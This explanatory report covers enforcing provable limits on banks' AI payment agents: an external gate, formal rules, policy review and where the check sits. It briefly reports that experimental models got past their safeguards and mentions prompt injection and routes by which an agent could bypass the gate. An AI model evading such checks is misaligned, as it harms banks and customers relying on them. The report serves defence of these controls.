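# Bounded AI agents in banking: setting operating limits that can be proved, and verifying them

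## What it means for a bank's AI agent to have limits it cannot exceed

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and issuing actions in other software. A program that reads a customer's complaint, looks up her transactions and pays her a refund is an agent, but a chatbot that only explains overdraft fees is not. Banks that use agents want to set limits on them. A limit is a condition that no executed action, or series of actions, may break, such as "no payment above £10,000". A bounded agent works within such limits. It is hard to make these limits hold whatever actions the model chooses, including when it has misread a request or someone has deliberately misled it.

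The model produces only text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request for one action, such as "pay £500 to account X", and ordinary software then carries out the request. Before that happens, a second program can examine the request and refuse it. This check enforces the limits that can be proved.

### How agents differ from earlier automation, and what banks use them for

Banks automated payments long before language models existed. A standing order pays a fixed sum on a fixed date, and a simple fraud filter holds card payments that meet conditions a programmer wrote down. Such software is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same result, and an auditor can read the program to learn what it may do. By contrast, nobody writes down an AI agent's steps in advance. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies on specifying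 and checking what agents do, describes the model as the part that selects and orders the tool calls. The survey stresses that the model plans by matching statistical patterns from its training data, not by sound logical inference. An agent may therefore take different sequences of actions when two customers make the same complaint in different words.

Kirsty Montignani, head of security data and AI at Lloyds Banking Group, called agents "probabilistic systems by nature" in a conference talk covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *Practical Lessons From Lloyds' Agentic AI Security Playbook*. She said that Lloyds relies on deterministic security tooling where agents interact with its current-account and loan systems. The need for such tooling is recent. In *Agents of change*, a June 2026 speech, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, recalled that around the start of the decade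 generative AI only created content on request. Developers began training models to reason through requests in late 2024, and current systems can chain actions on their own.

Many financial firms already run agents, though few let them act alone. The main British figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 80% of the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and execute. About two firms (2%) had deployed agents with broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) notes that fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments.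 These figures describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector. The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found lower adoption worldwide, with 52% of financial firms adopting agents in some form and 23% past the pilot stage.

Banks' agents mostly read, check and recommend. Lloyds uses a group of cooperating agents on suspected debit-card fraud. In 90 days they helped staff with more than 10,600 cases, and staff made every final decision. PKO Bank Polski has an agent that sorts customers' letters by topic and proposes how to handle them, and it has announced thirty more agents, some for complaints. Infor.pl's *Agenci AI już pracują w bankach. Ludzie wciąż patrzą im na ręce* reports both examples, as well as a Boston Consulting Group finding that agents make up no more than a tenth of the AI portfolio at 88% of 26 systemically important banks.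 The US bank BNY has an agent that validates payment instructions without broad access to company information, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots*. Goldman Sachs has been developing agents for trade accounting and for vetting new clients, according to Portfolio's *AI-ügynökökkel támad a Goldman Sachs* (2026).

JPMorgan Chase has also started a targeted pilot of Smart Cash, a tool that forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves funds to earn a better yield, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026). An employee could in principle approve each transfer, but Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* quotes Breeden as saying that having a person in the loop for every agent action is unlikely to be realistic. If she is right, something other than an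 employee will have to check most payments.

All of these agents belong to the bank. Customers also have their own agents, and in October 2026 JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Charles Schwab each said they block such agents from operating inside customer accounts, while Wells Fargo put the risk on the customer. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* attributes this to the inability of a bank's systems to distinguish an agent using a customer's password from the customer. A bank has more control over its own agent because it decides which credentials the agent holds and which software receives the agent's tool calls.

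### The limits US banks set in November 2026

Several large and mid-sized US banks have started to use that advantage. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (23 November 2026) cites banking and industry sources and describes new restrictions on the banks' internal agents. The banks were responding to incidents at AI laboratories in the summer of 2026, in which experimental models got past the safeguards around them. No bank had suffered such an incident itself.

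Reuters' sources, all anonymous, differ in how many support each detail. Four said that banks were limiting what their agents can access and separating them from critical systems. Two said that banks were giving agents fewer credentials, narrowing the activities and systems open to them, and isolating test environments from daily operations. Limits on how long an agent may keep working and on how much work it may do were each reported by one source. Four sources also mentioned reviews of "kill switches" for disconnecting a malfunctioning agent. Reuters ties none of these measures to a named bank, so the report is good evidence that banks are moving toward tighter limits, but weak evidence of how far any one bank has gone.

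The measures also differ in what they achieve. A cap on running time limits how much harm an agent can do before it stops, but not what kind. Withholding a credential is stricter, because an agent that cannot log in to the payment system cannot pay through it, whatever the model outputs. But an agent whose job is to make payments needs access to that system, so it must also have limits on which payments it may make, which a password alone cannot enforce.

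### A refund agent, and three meanings of "cannot"

Consider an invented agent that pays refunds to a bank's customers. The bank gives it four limits:

- It may pay at most £10,000 in one payment.
- It may pay at most £50,000 in total in any 24 hours.
- It may pay only to the account that the customer has on file.
- It needs an employee's approval for any payment above £2,000.

All four are hard limits, which block the action. A soft limit would only give a warning that the user can override. The approval requirement is a hard limit because the agent cannot override it, and a payment of £3,000 goes ahead only if an employee agrees.

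When the bank's managers say that this agent "cannot" pay more than £10,000, they may be making any of three claims.

They may mean that the bank told the model the limit. The instruction is then part of the text the model receives with each task. This takes almost no effort and probably makes compliance more likely, but the model processes the instruction together with everything else it reads, including the customer's message. That makes prompt injection possible, in which someone plants text in the material for the agent to treat as an instruction. One of Reuters' sources concluded from the summer's incidents that written instructions alone may not prevent unwanted actions.

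A bank that says its agent cannot exceed a limit may mean that the model usually keeps to the limit in tests. Suppose the bank runs 5,000 simulated requests and the model never asks to pay more than £10,000. That is useful evidence about how often the model breaks the limit. But a model that breaks it on average once in 20,000 requests would still have about a 78% chance of passing 5,000 independent tests, since (1 − 1/20,000)^5,000 is about 0.78. At 2,000 requests a day, it would then ask for a forbidden payment about every ten days. Published scores are far worse. Dantas and colleagues cite a safety benchmark of 2,000 test cases on which none of 16 agents scored above 60%. Newer models may well do better, but a higher score would still only measure how often they pass under the test's conditions. Naresh Raheja, a risk specialist who used to work at the US Office of the Comptroller of the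 Currency, told Reuters that agents can behave after deployment in ways that testing did not reveal.

Saying that an agent cannot exceed a limit may also mean that the bank's systems cannot carry out an action that exceeds it. If the model requests a £12,000 payment that is over its limit, whether through an error or because a fraudster manipulated it, the systems do not make the payment. Only this claim can be proved with present methods, because it concerns ordinary software, namely a program that compares numbers and a payment system that accepts instructions only from that program. Software of that size and kind is defined precisely enough to derive what it does on every input. Nobody can yet do the same for a large language model and every text it might receive.

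Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's whole task. This doesn't contradict the claim about execution, which is much narrower. They count a task as successful only if the agent completed it correctly and kept the safety requirement throughout. For the refund agent, success would require paying the right refund to the right person. The proof available to the bank covers only the four limits, and a payment can respect all of them and still be a mistake.

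### One refund of £1,500

The gate is a program that runs outside the model, examines each tool call, and allows or refuses it. Security engineers call such a program a reference monitor. The gate evaluates a rule set, which is the bank's limits written in a formal language. It takes the facts it needs from the bank's own records, never from the agent's statements, and these facts are called trusted evidence.

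A customer writes that the bank collected her £1,500 mortgage payment twice. The bank's system has already verified her identity and opened a case under her customer number. The agent reads the message and issues a tool call to look up her recent transactions. The gate allows the call because it moves no money, and the result shows two identical collections on the same day. The agent concludes that the bank owes her a refund for one of them. It then issues a second tool call, which has not yet moved any money but requests a payment of £1,500 to the account whose number the agent found in the case.

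The gate now takes the customer number from the case record and fetches the facts that the four limits require. In this example, the agent has paid out £31,200 in the previous 24 hours.

| Limit | Fact from the bank's records | Check |
|---|---|---|
| £10,000 a payment | none | 1,500 ≤ 10,000 |
| £50,000 in any 24 hours | £31,200 already paid | 31,200 + 1,500 = 32,700 ≤ 50,000 |
| Account on file | the account number stored for this customer | identical to the number in the tool call |
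| Approval above £2,000 | none at this amount | 1,500 ≤ 2,000, so no approval needed |

The amount is the only figure the agent supplies. This is safe as long as the gate forwards exactly the figure it checked, because the amount is part of the request rather than a factual claim. All four checks pass, so the gate sends the order to the payment system with a credential the agent does not have, and adds £1,500 to the running total. The payment system makes the payment, and the agent tells the customer that her money is on its way.

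If the agent had copied one digit of the account number wrongly, the third check would fail and the gate would refuse the payment. The gate would also refuse if the database with the running total did not respond, because it could not complete the second check. Engineers call a gate "fail-closed" if it refuses any action it cannot finish checking. A gate with the opposite default would let payments through when nobody could tell whether they were within the limit.

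The gate does not check whether the bank really collected the mortgage payment twice. If the agent had misread the transactions, the same £1,500 would have passed the same four checks, and the bank would have lost it. The remaining loss is the most a bank can lose in this way while the agent stays within every limit.

### The form of the proof

The claim that the system cannot execute a breach depends on four conditions. Let *a* be any action the system executes, *s* the true state at that moment, including all earlier payments, and *e* the evidence the gate reads.

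1. The rule set says what the bank means. If the rules permit *a* on a true description of *s*, then *a* breaks no limit as the bank intends it.
2. The evidence is true. *e* describes *s* correctly in every respect that the rules mention.
3. Every action passes the gate. If the system executes *a*, the gate has allowed *a*.
4. The gate is correct. It allows *a* only if the rules permit *a* on *e*.

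The system executed *a*, so by condition 3 the gate allowed it. By condition 4, the rules permit *a* on the evidence *e*. By condition 2, that evidence is a true description of *s*, so by condition 1 the action breaks no limit. Since *a* could be any executed action, no executed action breaks a limit. None of the four conditions is about the model, so the conclusion holds as long as the conditions do, even if the bank replaces the model or an attacker takes complete control of its output.

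Although the argument is about single actions, it also covers the £50,000 limit on a series of payments. If the payments in any 24-hour period add up to more than £50,000, one particular payment took the total over the limit, and the gate would have had to allow it. Requirements of this kind are called safety properties. They require that something bad never happens, and any breach shows at a definite moment. The requirement that every customer who is owed a refund eventually receives it is different, because no single moment shows that it has failed, and a gate cannot enforce it. A gate that refused every request would satisfy all four of the refund agent's limits without paying any refunds.

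If any one of the four conditions fails, the proof no longer supports its conclusion. Dantas and colleagues see weaknesses at every stage of the work on agents, from formal requirements that misstate what was intended to checks on inaccurate models of the system. A bank therefore has to make sure each condition holds separately, and each takes different work.

The bank has to meet the first condition when it writes the limits. Suppose the rules treat any account in the customer's record as "on file", including one that somebody added a minute ago. The gate could then apply the rules correctly and still allow a payment that the bank meant to forbid. A proof alone cannot show that the rules match what the bank means, because that meaning exists in policies and in people's heads. An SMT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions or shows that none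 exist, can help by searching for payments that the rules permit. The people responsible for the limit can then judge whether they meant to permit them.

The second and third conditions depend on where the bank places the check. Engineers have to choose which records the gate reads and make sure they are current when the payment goes out. A running total that lags by an hour would let the agent spend the same allowance twice. Engineers also have to close every other route to the money. If the agent's credentials still worked on an old interface for uploading batches of payments, the agent could bypass a gate that was working correctly. Both conditions can lapse when someone changes a database or connects a new tool, so the bank has to keep checking them while the agent runs and keep the records it needs to answer supervisors' questions.

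Mathematical proof is most useful for condition 4. A gate might mistakenly compare the running total with £50,000 before adding the new payment instead of after. With £49,000 already paid, it would allow another £10,000, bringing the total to £59,000. A few hundred tests could easily miss this error if none of them came close to the limit. A proof covers every combination of total and payment. Engineers can produce one with an SMT solver or with a theorem prover such as Lean, software in which a person or a program writes a proof and the computer checks each step.

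A bank still needs to test the model, protect it from planted instructions, handle refusals and calculate the remaining loss. This work secures none of the four conditions, but it addresses what the proof does not cover: how often the agent makes a wrong request, how much legitimate business the gate rejects, and how much money can still be lost through payments within the limits.

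## Writing the limits as rules a program can check

The first condition of the proof is that the rules match what the bank means. Before writing them, the bank has to know which of its limits a gate can enforce. A gate can enforce "at most £10,000 a payment" but not "pay every refund we owe", even though the second is just as precise, so vague wording is not the only obstacle.

### What a gate can enforce

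An execution trace is the list of events in one run of a system, in the order in which they happened, each with its time. Part of the refund agent's trace might look like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:02 | Account A becomes the customer's account on file |
| 14:10 | An employee approves request 71, £3,000 to account A |
| 14:11 | The payment system executes request 71, £3,000 to account A |

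A trace may be endless, since the bank might never switch the system off. A requirement divides traces into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It is a safety property if every unacceptable trace has a finite beginning that no continuation can make acceptable. In symbols, let P be the set of acceptable traces, σ a trace and σ[..i] its first i events. P is a safety property if, for every σ outside P, there is some i such that σ[..i] followed by any continuation is also outside P. Under the £10,000 limit, a finite sequence of events ending in a payment of £12,000 is such a beginning, because no later event can undo the breach.

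Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) proves that a monitor that watches a running system and stops it before a forbidden step can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor observes a single run, so it cannot enforce a requirement that compares several runs. It also cannot predict later events. If a run would be unacceptable were it to end now, the monitor must stop it immediately, even if later events could make it acceptable, because the run might end before they happen. An enforceable requirement that accepts a run must therefore also accept every initial part of that run. Finally, a monitor that rejects a run does so after a finite number of events, so every unacceptable run must be identifiable as unacceptable after finitely many events. Together, these three restrictions define a safety property.

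Schneider's monitor ends the whole run, while a gate refuses one tool call and lets the agent continue. His result also holds for gates, because he found that a monitor allowed to notify the program instead of halting it cannot enforce any more requirements.

A monitor still cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait longer than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. A breach occurs at a definite moment, but the monitor cannot prevent it because it cannot stop time from passing. A bank that promises to pay agreed refunds within five working days has the same problem. When the fifth day ends without a payment, there is no tool call for the gate to refuse. It is worth having a program alert an employee on the fourth day, but this only makes a late payment less likely.

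### Gates that hold actions back

A gate could do more than allow or refuse actions. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors that can also hold an action back, release it later, or insert an action of their own. The researchers require that whatever such a monitor lets through satisfies the requirement, and that if a run already satisfied it, the monitor does not change the run's meaning.

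Monitors of this kind can enforce every safety property that a halting monitor can, and some other requirements. Ligatti and colleagues call the larger class renewal properties. An endless run satisfies a renewal property exactly when it keeps returning to an acceptable state, however often it leaves.

Transactions are the typical case. Suppose the bank requires that a refund and its entry in the complaints register either both occur or neither does. After the first event, the run violates the rule until the second occurs. A gate that can only refuse would have to refuse whichever came first, so no refund would ever go out. An editing gate can hold the payment request until the agent submits the register entry, then release both.

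To do this, the gate has to respond to the agent as if the payment had already happened. Ligatti and colleagues point out that this is impossible when the next step depends on an outside system's answer, such as the reply to an email that the monitor has not yet sent. The same problem arises if the agent needs the payment system's reference number to write the register entry. Holding also fails for actions whose effect depends on their timing, such as a payment that has to go out before a daily cut-off.

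Even an editing gate cannot enforce a duty to pay eventually. Ligatti and colleagues show this with a rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. The rule is enforceable for one resource but not for two or more, because the openings and closings can overlap forever, leaving no moment when everything is closed. A bank's refund cases overlap in the same way, so the bank might settle every case and still always have one open.

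### Sorting a bank's limits

These results let a bank sort its limits before it spends any effort on writing rules.

| Limit | What the gate would need | Can a gate enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| At most £10,000 a payment | the tool call | yes |
| Only to the account on file | the tool call and the customer's record | yes |
| At most £50,000 in any 24 hours | earlier payments and their times | yes |
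| Approval before a payment above £2,000 | earlier approvals | yes |
| Payment and register entry only as a pair | the ability to hold one back | yes, if the action can wait |
| Agreed refunds within five working days | control over the clock | no |
| Every refund owed is paid eventually | knowledge of the future | no |
| Advice suits the customer | a judgement that no record contains | no |
| Lending is fair across groups of customers | runs that never happened, or later decisions | no |

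In principle, a gate can enforce limits that depend on earlier actions just as well as limits on a single call, provided it keeps a sufficient record of those actions. Basin et al. (2012) give history-dependent access rules as an example of what Schneider's monitors can enforce.

A requirement that advice be suitable can't be fully written as a checkable rule either, but for a different reason. The trace may contain the agent's recommendation, the customer's income and her answers to a questionnaire, but nobody has worked out how to compute from those facts whether the product suits her. The bank can turn part of that judgement into a rule that forbids the agent to recommend any product rated high-risk to a customer whose recorded risk tolerance is low, and a gate can enforce it. The bank should then claim only that the agent obeys this rule, because a customer can also get bad advice about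 a low-risk product.

Fair lending has at least two meanings, and a gate can enforce neither. It may mean that an applicant would have received the same decision had she belonged to another ethnic group. A gate cannot check this because it would have to compare the actual run with one that never took place. Fair lending may also mean that approval rates are similar across groups. The bank's records contain all the data needed to check this, but no single decision breaks the rule. If the first applicant from a group is refused, that group's approval rate is 0%, but the next fifty decisions may bring it close to the other groups' rates. A gate that treated the early imbalance as a breach would have to block a proper refusal.

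When a monitor cannot enforce a limit, the bank can sometimes enforce a stricter one that implies it. Schneider notes that the monitor then also stops runs that the original limit would have allowed. For example, a bank might forbid the agent to issue any lending decisions and leave them to employees. This rule stops the agent from lending unfairly by stopping it from lending at all, and it does not ensure that the employees' decisions are fair.

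### The refund agent's limits as formulas

All four of the refund agent's limits are enforceable. To write them exactly, engineers need names for the events in the trace:

- pay(r, c, a, x): the payment system executes request r, paying £x to account a for customer c.
- file(c, a): account a becomes the account on file for customer c.
- approve(r, c, a, x): an employee approves request r with exactly these details.

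They also need words for time. Logicians call the following ones temporal operators. "Always φ" means that the condition φ holds at every event in the trace. The others look only backwards, and are therefore called past-time operators:

- "Once φ" means that φ held at some event up to and including the present one.
- "Before φ" means that φ held at the event just before this one.
- "φ since ψ" means that ψ held at some event up to now and that φ has held at every event after it.

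With an arrow for "if … then", the limits become:

```
(1) always [ pay(r,c,a,x) → x ≤ 10,000 ]

(2) always [ pay(r,c,a,x) → total24 ≤ 50,000 ]

(3) always [ pay(r,c,a,x) →
             (no file(c,b) with b ≠ a) since file(c,a) ]

(4) always [ pay(r,c,a,x) and x > 2,000 →
             before( (no payment of r) since approve(r,c,a,x) ) ]
```

In formula 2, total24 is the sum of the agent's payments over the last 24 hours, including the current payment. Formula 3 requires that account a became the customer's account on file at some point and that no other account has replaced it since.

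Formula 4 uses "since" so that each approval covers only one payment. A simpler version would require only "once approve(r,c,a,x)", and the trace above would satisfy it. But that condition stays true forever after the approval, so once an employee had approved request 71, the agent could have the £3,000 paid a second and third time. The approval must also specify the amount and the account. If it specified only the request, an employee could approve £3,000 and the agent could then change the amount to £9,000.

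The gate doesn't have to reread the whole trace at every call. Let vᵢ be the truth of "φ since ψ" after event i, with v₀ false. Then

vᵢ = ψᵢ or (φᵢ and vᵢ₋₁),

so one stored value, updated at each event, replaces the entire history. For the refund agent, the gate needs each customer's current account, the approvals not yet used, and a list of the last 24 hours' payments. A formula with "eventually" in it would have no such update, because its truth depends on events that have not happened yet.

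Formula 2 checks the total only when there is a payment. This covers every 24-hour period, because only a payment can take the total over the limit.

A policy language that engineers actually use may not have these operators. Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services for access rules, keeps no history between requests. The gate has to calculate the total itself and pass it in with the request. The £50,000 limit is then a short rule, here with amounts in pence:

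```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.paidLast24h + context.amount > 5000000 };
```

Cedar allows a request only if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does. Writing the limit as a "forbid" rule therefore means that no permission added later can override it. But the rule is reliable only if the program that calculates paidLast24h is correct, and the name doesn't guarantee that the value covers the last 24 hours.

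### A calendar day is not 24 hours

Banks often write limits "per day", and the easiest way to program one is a counter that returns to zero at midnight. Suppose the £50,000 limit uses such a counter. At 23:55 the agent requests five payments of £10,000, each with an employee's approval. The counter reaches exactly £50,000, so the gate allows them all. At 00:05, after the counter has reset, the agent requests five more, and the gate allows those too. The bank has paid out £100,000 in ten minutes without breaking the rule as written.

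Under formula 2, the gate refuses the sixth payment. When the request arrives at 00:05, the agent has already paid £50,000 in the previous 24 hours, and another £10,000 would bring the total to £60,000. The agent has to wait until 23:55 that evening, when the first five payments drop out of the total.

Approvals may not prevent this. Twenty-five payments of £2,000 before midnight and twenty-five after it add up to the same £100,000, and none of them needs an employee's approval. The bank could pay out even more within 24 hours on the weekend in March when British clocks go forward, because that Sunday lasts only 23 hours. Payments totalling £50,000 at 23:45 on Saturday, another £50,000 on Sunday and another £50,000 at 00:15 on Monday would all pass, and the bank would have paid £150,000 in 23 and a half hours.

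The correct rule uses slightly more computing resources, because the gate has to store the time and amount of each recent payment instead of a single number. If that is too slow, the gate can keep hourly subtotals and count the whole of the oldest hour, including payments already more than 24 hours old. This method will occasionally block a payment that is within the limit, but it will never approve one that exceeds it.

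Either reading of "per day" can be valid. A bank may want a limit per calendar day, for example, because its accounts close at midnight. The mistake is promising the board one limit and programming the other. No check of the counter's code would find this mistake, because the code does what the engineer intended.

### Translating a written policy

Mistakes like this happen when someone turns a sentence into a rule. Language models can now write the first draft, and the results look convincing. In their survey of work on agents' safety, Dantas and colleagues call this translation the bottleneck of the field. They report that models produce formally valid text more than 90% of the time, but on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations into a planning language had the right meaning.

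Those two percentages come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which tested how well models turn English descriptions of planning puzzles into PDDL, a language for stating a starting position and a goal. The puzzles were about stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. The researchers converted each answer into a graph and checked whether it described the same problem as the reference solution. Of the descriptions that GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% were valid PDDL and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve, but only 24.8% described the right problem. The 34.2% figure is for a smaller model, Gemma 2 27B, after extra training on the task. Because the range covers two models from 2024 on toy puzzles, and Dantas and colleagues give the claim their lowest grade of certainty, it doesn't show how often models would mistranslate bank policies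 today. The gap between a translation that runs and one that is right probably does carry over to bank policies.

More recent results on access rules are much better, but the rules still need to be reviewed before use. In *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote 200 Cedar policies directly from written requirements, and 66.0% of them allowed exactly the same requests as the reference policy. *AutoCedar* also cites earlier results of 45.8% for models without explicit reasoning and 93.7% for reasoning models. Accuracy was worse when the model also had to choose the vocabulary, meaning the types of user, action and attribute that the rules refer to. Of 316 requests drawn from documents in healthcare, education and conference management, the model's vocabulary could express 253, and its policies decided only 109 of those correctly.

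One way to improve the drafts is to have other programs criticise them. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, give a model the agent's instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the written policy, and ask it for Cedar rules. A "hard critic" uses Cedar's own tools to check each draft for syntax errors, names that don't exist, rules that contradict each other and rules that can never have an effect. A "soft critic", another language model, judges whether the rules match the original text. The first model uses both sets of comments to revise its draft, and the process repeats until the draft is good enough.

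The hard critic's verdicts are reliable, but they cover only a rule's form. A rule with a calendar-day counter would pass all its checks. Only the soft critic could flag the counter, and it relies on a language model's judgment.

Mondl and colleagues tested the method on agents that work with medical records, under a synthetic policy of 88 rules. The generated Cedar rules covered more of the policy than the 23 rules that earlier researchers had programmed by hand. On ordinary tasks, with no attempt to manipulate the agent, the Cedar rules blocked between 94% and 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record. Mondl and colleagues present this as a strong result, but it could also mean that the rules were far too strict. The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's details and obtain confirmation before any change, and the benchmark's agents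 may not have done so. The experiment measured how much of the policy the rules covered, not whether the agents could still do their work, so it cannot settle whether the rules were too strict. Mondl and colleagues do warn that developers tend to switch the protection off when rules are overly narrow.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) give clearer evidence in *VerifierBench* that models write checks that are too strict. They asked 19 models to write programs that judge whether an agent has completed a task properly, then ran those programs on 4,993 solutions the models had not seen. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of the valid ones.

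In one task, set in a simulated bank, an agent had to submit a customer's credit card application and record her reason for closing an account. It was also allowed to look up her past disputes, which changes nothing in the records. GPT-6 Astra, the highest-scoring model in the main comparison, wrote a check that left this lookup off its list of permitted tools. The check then rejected all nine valid solutions because it treated the lookup as an unsupported change. The model had tested the check beforehand, but its test solution didn't use the lookup either, and the test failed because the model had used up its allowance for running code. It submitted the check before any test had shown that it would accept a correct solution.

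These programs check finished tasks, whereas a gate checks single calls, so the percentages do not transfer directly, but the mistake with the list can also happen with a gate. If a bank's engineers let a model write the list of calls the refund agent may make, and the model leaves out the transaction lookup, the agent can't investigate any complaints. The bank will notice that mistake on the first day, but a rule that allows too much can go unnoticed for years.

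### Reviewing the rules

A bank therefore needs a review that finds both kinds of error, and the person who owns the policy has to take part. For the refund agent, that person might be the head of customer complaints. She knows what the limits are for but probably can't read formula 4, so the engineers have to ask her questions she can answer.

The first of these concerns vocabulary. Schneider gives the example of a rule against sending any message after reading a file. The rule works only if "send" covers every way of sending a message, including those deep in the system. For the refund agent, the equivalent word is "pay". If the agent can also credit a card, reverse a fee or issue a goodwill voucher, somebody has to decide whether those count towards the £50,000. Mistakes at this level are especially dangerous because every later check uses the same words. Vatsa and colleagues illustrate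 this with a music app in which band members may download their album. If the vocabulary has only a general role called "band member", the members of any band can download it, and no later check can reveal the error.

The owner can then go through the policy one sentence at a time. In Vatsa and colleagues' system, a model translates each sentence into a small condition, and a reviewer sees that condition in plain English beside the original sentence. Once the reviewer has approved all the conditions, the system combines them into two kinds of test. A "floor" describes requests that the finished rules must allow, and a "ceiling" describes the most they may allow. For the refund agent, one floor would require the rules to allow a £500 refund to the account on file whenever it fits within the daily limit. The floor guards against the over-strict rules that were so common in VerifierBench's results.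 With this method, 89.0% of the 200 policies matched the reference, against 66.0% without it.

Next, the owner writes down the result she expects for each boundary case before she sees the gate's output, so that the output cannot influence her answer.

| Case | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| £10,000.00, approved | allow |
| £10,000.01, approved | refuse |
| £2,000.00, no approval | allow |
| £2,000.01, no approval | refuse |
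| £1,000.00 when £49,000 has gone out | allow |
| £1,000.01 when £49,000 has gone out | refuse |
| £3,000 on an approval for £2,500 | refuse |
| £10,000, approved, exactly 24 hours after five payments of £10,000 | owner decides |
| £1,500 to an account that went on file a minute ago | owner decides |

The cases must include requests that the gate should allow and requests it should refuse. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) counts a translated policy as correct only if it compiles, meets a style check and passes tests of both kinds. A handful of tests is still weak evidence. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) reports that when the developers of an earlier translation system planted errors in correct policies, their five tests caught 9.2% of the errors.

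An SMT solver can search for the cases that nobody thought of. The engineers describe ten payments by their times and amounts, and ask the solver for values that meet all of these conditions:

- Each payment is at most £10,000.
- The payments on each calendar date total at most £50,000.
- All ten fall within 24 hours.
- Together they come to more than £50,000.

If the bank's rule uses a calendar-day counter, the solver will find a solution, perhaps the ten payments on either side of midnight. Engineers call this a counterexample. The owner can look at the list of payments and say she never meant to allow it, without understanding the solver. If the engineers replace the second condition with formula 2, the solver shows that no solution exists for ten payments. Showing the same for any number of payments, and for the gate's actual code, requires the kind of proof that a later section describes.

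The solver can only find errors in what the engineers describe to it. Cedar comes with a tool that compares two sets of rules and produces a concrete request on which they differ. But the tool examines one request at a time and treats paidLast24h as a number that could have any value. It would find nothing wrong with the rule shown earlier, even if the program that computes that number reset it every midnight. To find that error, the engineers have to describe the payments and the clock as well.

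A solver can also only compare formal statements, so when it finds that the rules allow a payment to an account that went on file a minute ago, someone has to decide whether that is a mistake. The customer may have just corrected a typing error, or a fraudster may have just taken over her profile. If the owner decides that a new account should not count straight away, the engineers can add a minimum age to the "since" in formula 3 and rerun all the cases.

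The final approval should come from a person. Vatsa and colleagues' system also accepts a language model as the reviewer, which is quicker but riskier. In the bank simulation, the model's check and test left out the same lookup, and a second model could easily share the first one's misreading. The owner signs the list of sentences with their plain-English conditions, her answers to the boundary cases and her decision on each counterexample. The engineers keep that list with the rules and link each rule to the sentence it came from. When the bank later raises the £2,000 threshold, they can see which formula and cases depend on it, and the owner needs to review only those.

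## Placing the check where every action must pass it

Even perfect rules have no effect on a payment that never reaches the gate. The proof requires that every action reaches the gate and that the gate's evidence is true. Both conditions depend on where engineers put the gate and what they connect to it.

### The three requirements for a reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. A panel of experts assumed that one of those people was hostile and could run any program he liked on the machine. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out the panel's answer, a reference monitor that checks every attempt by a program to use data or another program. It has to meet three requirements:

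- Every attempt goes through it, without exception.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The panel's assumption also suits a bank's agent, because the proof has to hold even if an attacker controls everything the model writes.

Anderson argues that a program exempt from the first requirement, and so allowed to skip the check, becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the other two requirements itself. Suppose an overnight batch program pays refunds without going through the gate, and the agent can add lines to the file the program reads. The batch program then controls which of the agent's payments go out, so the bank has to protect and verify it as carefully as the gate.

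Anderson's example of failure was a Honeywell computer. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended that restriction whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf, such as when reading a file. The operating system could not be relied on as the monitor either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to analyse completely, and testers had broken into it several times.

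A gate for refunds can be much smaller. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) gives three sets of rules, for customer service agents in retail, airlines and telecoms, in a total of 583 lines. That total excludes the code that fetches the evidence and sends the calls, which the bank also has to keep short.

### Six places for the check

A bank could put the check in the agent's instructions, at the payment network, or at several points in between.

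| Place | What it can see | What could reach the money without passing it | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | everything the model reads | any tool call | costs almost nothing and can cover matters of judgement |
| The agent framework | tool calls, and where the agent found each value | tools with their own connections, other programs on the same computer | has the most information about the task |
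| A gateway in front of the tools | tool calls, approvals, the bank's records | any interface or credential left outside it | one small program can check all four refund limits |
| The core banking system | every change to an account, whatever requested it | money held in other systems, administrators' direct changes | still works if the gateway fails |
| The payment network | amount, sender and recipient of payments between banks | transfers inside the bank, other networks | runs independently of the bank's software |
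| A smart contract or limited credential | the payment and the conditions written into it | any other money or credential the agent can use | whoever releases the money enforces the limit |

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that rules in an agent's instructions meet none of Anderson's three requirements. Instructions are still useful because they probably reduce the number of requests the gate has to refuse.

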